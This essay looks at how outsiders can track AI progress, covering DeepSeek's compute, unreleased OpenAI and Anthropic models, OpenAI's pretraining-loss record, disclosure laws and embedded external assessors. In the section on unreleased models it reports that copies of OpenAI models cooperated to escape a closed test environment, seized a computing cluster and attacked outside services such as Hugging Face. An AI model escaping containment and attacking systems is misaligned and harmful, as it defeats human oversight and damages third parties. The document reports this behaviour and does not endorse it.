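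People were most surprised by how small the gap was. R1 followed o1 by a little over four months, and DeepSeek charged about 4% of OpenAI's price. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* argues that rivals were bound to copy o1 quickly, but that it was shocking for a little-known Chinese startup to get there first. DeepSeek had released R1-Lite two months before R1, but it was only a preview, and a reader would have had to trust DeepSeek's test results. Liang thought the earlier excitement about V2 in Silicon Valley came from surprise that a Chinese company had done the work, which he considered fairly ordinary by American standards.

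### The case against counting sites

A count of large data centers would have given no warning of R1. Using Parshall's figures for H100 servers, V3's chips would have needed:

2,048 × 1.28 kW × 0.8 × 1.6 ≈ 3.4 MW

That figure includes cooling and is well below the 10 megawatts at which satellite detection becomes reliable. An analyst who ranked developers by the size of their sites would have put DeepSeek far down the list. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* uses V3 to argue that better methods could keep improving models even if compute stopped growing, and that export controls cannot completely stop a country from developing models near the frontier.

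DeepSeek was also easy to follow only because it chose to publish its work. Liang told his interviewer that the company lost nothing by publishing papers and earned respect for it. If he had kept the V2 paper, the description of the cluster and R1-Lite secret, outsiders would still have had the 2023 interview, staff who might talk, and perhaps some chip orders, but little idea of how good the models were. The case is therefore a strong argument for watching researchers and publications as well as buildings, but weaker evidence that a developer could do the same work in secret, because DeepSeek never tried to.

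### The case for a capable follower

Egan considers DeepSeek's results consistent with known trends, and notes that reproducing an approach takes far fewer resources than discovering it. OpenAI had shown that a model could learn to reason through reinforcement learning and that it did better with more time to think. DeepSeek still had to work out how to do this, but it already knew that the approach worked. Egan adds that many people believe DeepSeek also used OpenAI's know-how, either by training on o1's answers or through informal conversations in Silicon Valley.

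DeepSeek's history differs greatly from Yudkowsky's scenario of AGI built in a basement. DeepSeek used 200 times as many chips for V3 as the ten that Steven Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI would need, and over 160 times as much computation. The chips were Nvidia H800s, which Nvidia later confirmed it had delivered before the United States restricted them. DeepSeek also built on other people's published research and published its own, so its history looks more like the shared progress that Robin Hanson expected. In 2024, Liang said, "Money has never been the problem for us", and named the bans on advanced chips as the problem.

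Rhodium Group predicted early in 2025 that other companies would use DeepSeek's methods to train bigger models on just as many chips. The investors who sold Nvidia's shares had feared that companies would need fewer chips. Rhodium has been right so far, as the computing power of the largest AI data center has grown more than tenfold since August 2024.

### DeepSeek since R1

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026 and a smaller model, V4.1-Flash, on September 10. DeepSeek reported that V4.1-Flash did better than two leading Chinese models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, on several tests of coding and computer use. On some tests it outscored two American models, Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026). But GPT-5.6 Sol was no longer OpenAI's best model, because OpenAI had released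 GPT-6 Astra a week before V4.1-Flash came out.

The most detailed evidence about the gap comes from leaked minutes of a meeting between Liang and investors, which spread online in July 2026. Zhang summarized them for the news outlet Yicai in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. According to the minutes, DeepSeek believed it was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies, with about a twentieth of their computing power. It had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months.

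DeepSeek has not confirmed the minutes. *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么* (李 and 温, 2026) reports that an institutional investor in the company said a longer transcript was genuine and the meeting took place in May. Liang was raising money, much of it for chips, so he had a reason to blame the gap on a lack of chips. A company that may hold smuggled chips also has a reason to understate how many it has. If the number is roughly right, though, Patel's guess of 50,000 in 2024 was much too high.

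Liang's estimate of the gap has barely changed. In 2024 he said that people often put China one or two years behind the United States. R1 reached o1's level in four months, but only in one kind of ability and soon after a new method had appeared, so this did not mean that DeepSeek would stay four months behind in everything.

DeepSeek now wants far more computing power. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that the company raised $7 billion in its first round of outside investment, then suspended a second round partly because Liang was frustrated by a leak. DeepSeek reportedly plans to add about a gigawatt at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia by building its own data center and using space in other companies' buildings (凤凰网, *DeepSeek拟在内蒙古建设大型AI数据中心 增加1吉瓦算力*, 2026, summarizing Bloomberg).

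Signs of the plan appeared about three months before Bloomberg's report. In April 2026 DeepSeek advertised for data center managers and engineers in Ulanqab, and the city government's website mentioned the company's arrival around the same time, according to 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek计划在乌兰察布建设吉瓦级数据中心，凸显能源体制优势* (2026). Satellite images alone might not have been enough to identify the site, because more than a dozen companies have projects in the city. One of them, Envision, opened a campus in August with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026).

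In September, reports put the order for Ulanqab at 160,000 or more of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips. At the reported price of 250,000 yuan each, they would cost at least 40 billion yuan, or about $6 billion, according to 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek计划在乌兰察布建设1GW数据中心，AI成本竞争转向Token生产端* (2026). That is most of what DeepSeek raised. It is also probably too few chips to fill the site:

1,000,000 kW ÷ 160,000 chips ≈ 6.3 kW per chip

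Huawei's older chips at Horinger need about 1.5 kilowatts each, including a share of the power used by other equipment. The new ones may need more, but probably not four times as much.

These plans mostly support the view of DeepSeek as a capable follower, because following now takes more hardware too. GPT-6 Astra's pretraining used an estimated 85 times as much compute as GPT-4. If DeepSeek wanted to follow it as it followed GPT-4, with a sixth of the compute and a run of two months, it would need:

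2,048 × 85 ≈ 174,000 H800s

At V3's power per chip, that is about 285 megawatts. Newer chips would need less power, but the site would still be large enough for satellites to find. DeepSeek could use fewer chips if it accepted a longer training run or a wider gap. A developer with a small site may therefore be able to reproduce a dangerous ability a few years later, so a government that worries about that ability, rather than about who is ahead, should not be too reassured.

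Outsiders may also have less evidence about DeepSeek's models in future. In December 2026 DeepSeek published a risk-management framework that includes restrictions on releasing the weights (the trained parameters) of its most capable models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). Until now, anyone who doubted DeepSeek's test results could download its main models and check.

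## Unreleased models and surprise from inside known companies

DeepSeek surprised people because it had few chips. OpenAI and Anthropic have also surprised people, even though their chips are in some of the most closely watched buildings in the world. The size of Stargate Abilene is public, but only insiders know what the unreleased models running there can do.

A company can start using a model as soon as it has trained one, or even earlier, by using copies saved during training. The model is a file that runs on chips already in place, so nothing changes outside the building. The ideas behind it exist in code, meetings and internal messages. Before releasing the model, the company has to test it, set a price and find enough chips to serve customers, and it may decide that the model is too dangerous or too expensive to sell. At OpenAI, a safety committee of the board can also hold a model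 back. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, committee chair Zico Kolter testified in court that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. The group doesn't know when the committee made those requests or why.

### The olympiad, Mythos and two famous problems

On July 19, 2025, the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced that an experimental model had earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students. It solved five of the six problems under the contestants' time limits, without tools or internet access. The public had little reason to expect this from the models it could use. MathArena, a project that tests models on new competition problems, had found that the best public model earned 13 of 42 points on the same problems, too few for a bronze medal. But a Google system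 had reached silver level a year before, so the result was less surprising to people who remembered that, and Google announced its own gold-medal score two days after OpenAI. Wei wrote that OpenAI did not plan to release anything with this level of mathematical ability for several months, and GPT-5, which came out in August, was a different model.

Anthropic first used an early version of Claude Mythos internally on February 24, 2026, according to its system card, the document that describes a new model's tests and risks. In late March, *Fortune* reported on a draft announcement of the model, which Anthropic had accidentally left in a publicly searchable data store. On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it to selected organizations to find and fix flaws in their software, but did not offer it to the public. IFP describes Mythos as a significant jump in the cybersecurity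 abilities of frontier models. For about a month, then, a company with well-known data centers had an unusually capable hacking tool, and outsiders had no specific warning of it.

In July 2026, outsiders learned about some unreleased OpenAI models because the models attacked systems outside the company. According to IFP, several copies worked together to break out of a closed test environment and take over one of OpenAI's computing clusters, then attacked outside services, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

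OpenAI's next surprise was in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars, asks whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents, programs that pursue a task without step-by-step instructions, found the solution in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). Together they worked for:

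10,000 agents × 88 hours = 880,000 hours, or about 100 years

That much work is still a small load for a large data center. Even if each agent had needed its own Blackwell chip, the group would have drawn about 21 megawatts, or 2% of a gigawatt site's capacity, for less than four days.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra five days before it published the proof, but it probably found the proof with a later model. Based on the labels on a chart that OpenAI published in November, gw (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, guesses in *gw's Shortform* that the model was either GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal one that shared its pretraining. Neither model was public in September. A few people outside OpenAI knew that a solution might be near, because the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster was working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about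 this unpublished work, while OpenAI denies having seen it.

In the most recent case, on December 4, 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Two spaces are smoothly equivalent if one can be turned into the other without creating creases or corners. The conjecture said that any space continuously equivalent to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly equivalent to it. The model constructed "exotic" spheres for which this is false. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that the work fills six papers and that the main result has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

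OpenAI has not released the model, but the company's November chart included an unreleased model that predicted text better than GPT-6.2 Astra. A careful reader therefore knew 12 days in advance that OpenAI had something stronger than its public models, but could not have guessed that it would settle this problem.

### How long companies use models before release

These cases, together with GPT-4, give a rough idea of the delay:

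| Model | In internal use by | Outside access | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022, when training ended | March 14, 2023 | About 7 months |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | July 2025 | Not for "several months" | Several months or more |
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24, 2026 | April 7, 2026, for selected organizations | 6 weeks |
| The Navier–Stokes model | September 8, 2026 | November 18, 2026, if it was GPT-6.2 Astra | At least 10 weeks |
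| The unreleased model on OpenAI's chart | November 22, 2026 | None by early December | At least 2 weeks |

OpenAI listed GPT-6.2 Astra on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, on November 18, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

The known delays run from six weeks to seven months, so two to four months is a reasonable guess for a new frontier model in 2026. The real average may be longer, because companies rarely say when they first used a model and the table can't include models they never mentioned.

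A delay of the same length also hides more if progress is faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. It estimated that on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If that is right, a three-month delay now hides as much progress as a six-month delay once did. METR was not very sure of the estimate and would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Including other developers' models in the calculation gave a factor of 1.4.

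### What OpenAI's loss record measures

The clearest evidence of hidden progress is a set of pretraining losses that OpenAI kept private until November 2026. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The overall loss is the average over all these points, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) calls the same quantity log-perplexity and argues that progress on this kind of prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI.

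OpenAI tested its models on some of its own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while the unreleased model has reached 0.732, according to 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026). If these are averages per token:

e^(−0.91) ≈ 0.40

e^(−0.732) ≈ 0.48

GPT-4 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40%, and the new model gives it about 48%. The difference may be important because OpenAI says its models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of around 0.76, which corresponds to a probability of about 47%.

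Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the record for METR and left the unreleased model out. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that:

0.156 ÷ 0.022 ≈ 7.1

So loss, one measure of the models, has been falling about seven times faster than before. This does not mean that the models are seven times as capable. The earlier rate was low because OpenAI's base models had hardly changed for years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart.

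### Why chip sales did not reveal the change

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023 (*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, 2026). An analyst who watched only chip sales would have seen growth slow after 2023 and then stay fairly steady, with no sign that OpenAI's models were about to improve much faster.

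One reason is that Epoch's figure covers every company's chips and every use of them. OpenAI could move chips from inference or small experiments to a large pretraining run without buying more, and this may be much of what happened. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of computing power ready to use. If gw is right, the acceleration is partly catching up and may not last.

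Better methods and data also leave no trace in chip sales. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the publicly known methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply:

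12 × 3.7 ≈ 44

A company with the same chips could therefore train as if it had 44 times as many. Patel and Han used at most 10^19 FLOP per model, less than a hundred-millionth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra's pretraining, so the factor could be quite different at the frontier. Their methods and datasets were also public, and outsiders cannot make a similar estimate for data that a company collects or generates itself.

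Even knowing OpenAI's exact compute would not have been enough. Under the usual scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its training compute, each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last. Cotra and Denain note that these laws would suggest a slowdown.

Some outsiders did have clues. In about March 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a new model as the result of two years of research, and gw thinks the acceleration can largely be explained from such public information. But an executive's hints are hard to distinguish from marketing until the numbers come out, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the chart as finally some evidence from inside a closed company that pretraining was still improving.

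### Doubts about the measure

The acceleration in loss is better established than any acceleration in what the models can do. OpenAI used a fairly small amount of test data, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, which could make their losses hard to compare, though that change came long before February 2026.

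Loss also doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capabilities and o3 scored 149. An outsider with OpenAI's whole loss record would have missed the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, as would one with data on chip sales.

Two indexes based on test results, ECI and MCI, do not show the break in trend that appears in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR researchers that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers, which could hide the change. It is also possible that lower loss has not yet brought a matching improvement on most tasks.

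Nor does a loss value tell anyone which abilities to expect. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which ones would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. At the rate since February, OpenAI would get there from 0.732 in:

(0.732 − 0.70) ÷ 0.156 ≈ 0.21 years, or 2.5 months

(0.732 − 0.68) ÷ 0.156 ≈ 0.33 years, or 4 months

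That would be between February and late March 2027, if the trend continues. Outsiders can make this forecast only because OpenAI published the record.

Pachocki wants companies to use loss to set common limits, which each would cross only after it had become better at understanding and monitoring its models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by publishing Anthropic's own curve. He likes loss as a research tool but sees drawbacks in using it to set a limit, because companies could get around the limit by relying more on reinforcement learning, or spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. Both companies published voluntarily, and either could stop.

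### What companies have to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers some risks from models that a company has not released. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP, and those with annual revenue above $500 million face the strictest rules. These larger developers must publish a framework that includes how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must also send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The summaries are confidential, and a company does not have to publish a report on a model until it deploys that model.

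Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to provide a detailed safety report when they put a model on the European market. The EU's AI Act also requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP, which can be well before release. But the Act mainly covers products, and a model that a company uses only for its own research may fall outside it.

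Under both systems, officials may learn things that the public doesn't. But the rules concern danger, and much of what surprised people in 2025 and 2026 was not obviously dangerous. OpenAI had no clear duty to tell anyone about a model that could disprove a conjecture in topology, because such a model is not in itself a catastrophic risk. Fist, Khan and colleagues find in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that disclosure rules do not cover most of the information that would show how far companies have automated AI research.

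Three bills in Congress would go further. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require confidential reports to the Commerce Department on catastrophic risks from internal use, and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover internal models that show, without being prompted, that they can substantially speed up AI research. The third would protect whistleblowers. Fist and colleagues support these reporting duties but would let companies decide how much to publish about the science of their models.

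### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have both given outside assessors access. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can redact confidential information.

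METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that progress has doubled in speed, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say which of them depended on missing evidence. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment, which is better than having to trust Anthropic's.

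Publication is also slow compared with the pace of development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on July 15. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The public learned this on November 5, 16 weeks later.

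OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine human control. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. None of the four is there mainly to tell the public what OpenAI's unreleased models can do.

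Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will be able to test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally over six weeks. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce has agreed to publish results only about released models, and OpenAI can request redactions. The safety committee of OpenAI's board will receive all the findings, so someone outside management will see them.

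This restriction dates back to at least 2025, when OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* quoted contract terms that treat unreleased models and everything they produce as confidential and require OpenAI's written approval before an assessor publishes. The confidentiality term applies only if the model is not public on the planned publication date, so releasing the model lifts that particular restriction. An assessor who saw a model solve a famous problem in August would have to wait for OpenAI to announce the result or release the model.

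NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman promised assessors "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Even Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, according to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's (2026) *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI replied to critics that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

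### The companies' reasons for secrecy

Anthropic says it keeps some information confidential because it could help people with bad intentions, and some because it is commercially sensitive, such as how much compute the company has and how it trains its models. It told METR that the redactions were meant to keep out details that could speed up other developers. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the loss record would give competitors a better idea of OpenAI's position. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

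These concerns are reasonable, especially for training methods, but less convincing for broad measures of progress. Fist and colleagues think leading companies in the United States and China probably already understand the general trends, and note that OpenAI published the design and training methods of GPT-3 in 2020. A loss curve shows that a company has found something without showing what. OpenAI and Anthropic evidently decided that publishing theirs was an acceptable risk.

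Employees can reveal what formal reports leave out. SB 53 protects certain employees who tell California's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager at the company about a serious danger. Employees have also spoken publicly as a group. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop ways to slow automated AI research if necessary.

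Speaking up alone is riskier. OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, and they later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise on embedded assessors. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside groups that investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Whistleblower laws protect employees who warn about danger or lawbreaking, but not employees who share other news. An employee who told a reporter that an internal model had just solved a famous mathematical problem would probably be leaking a trade secret.
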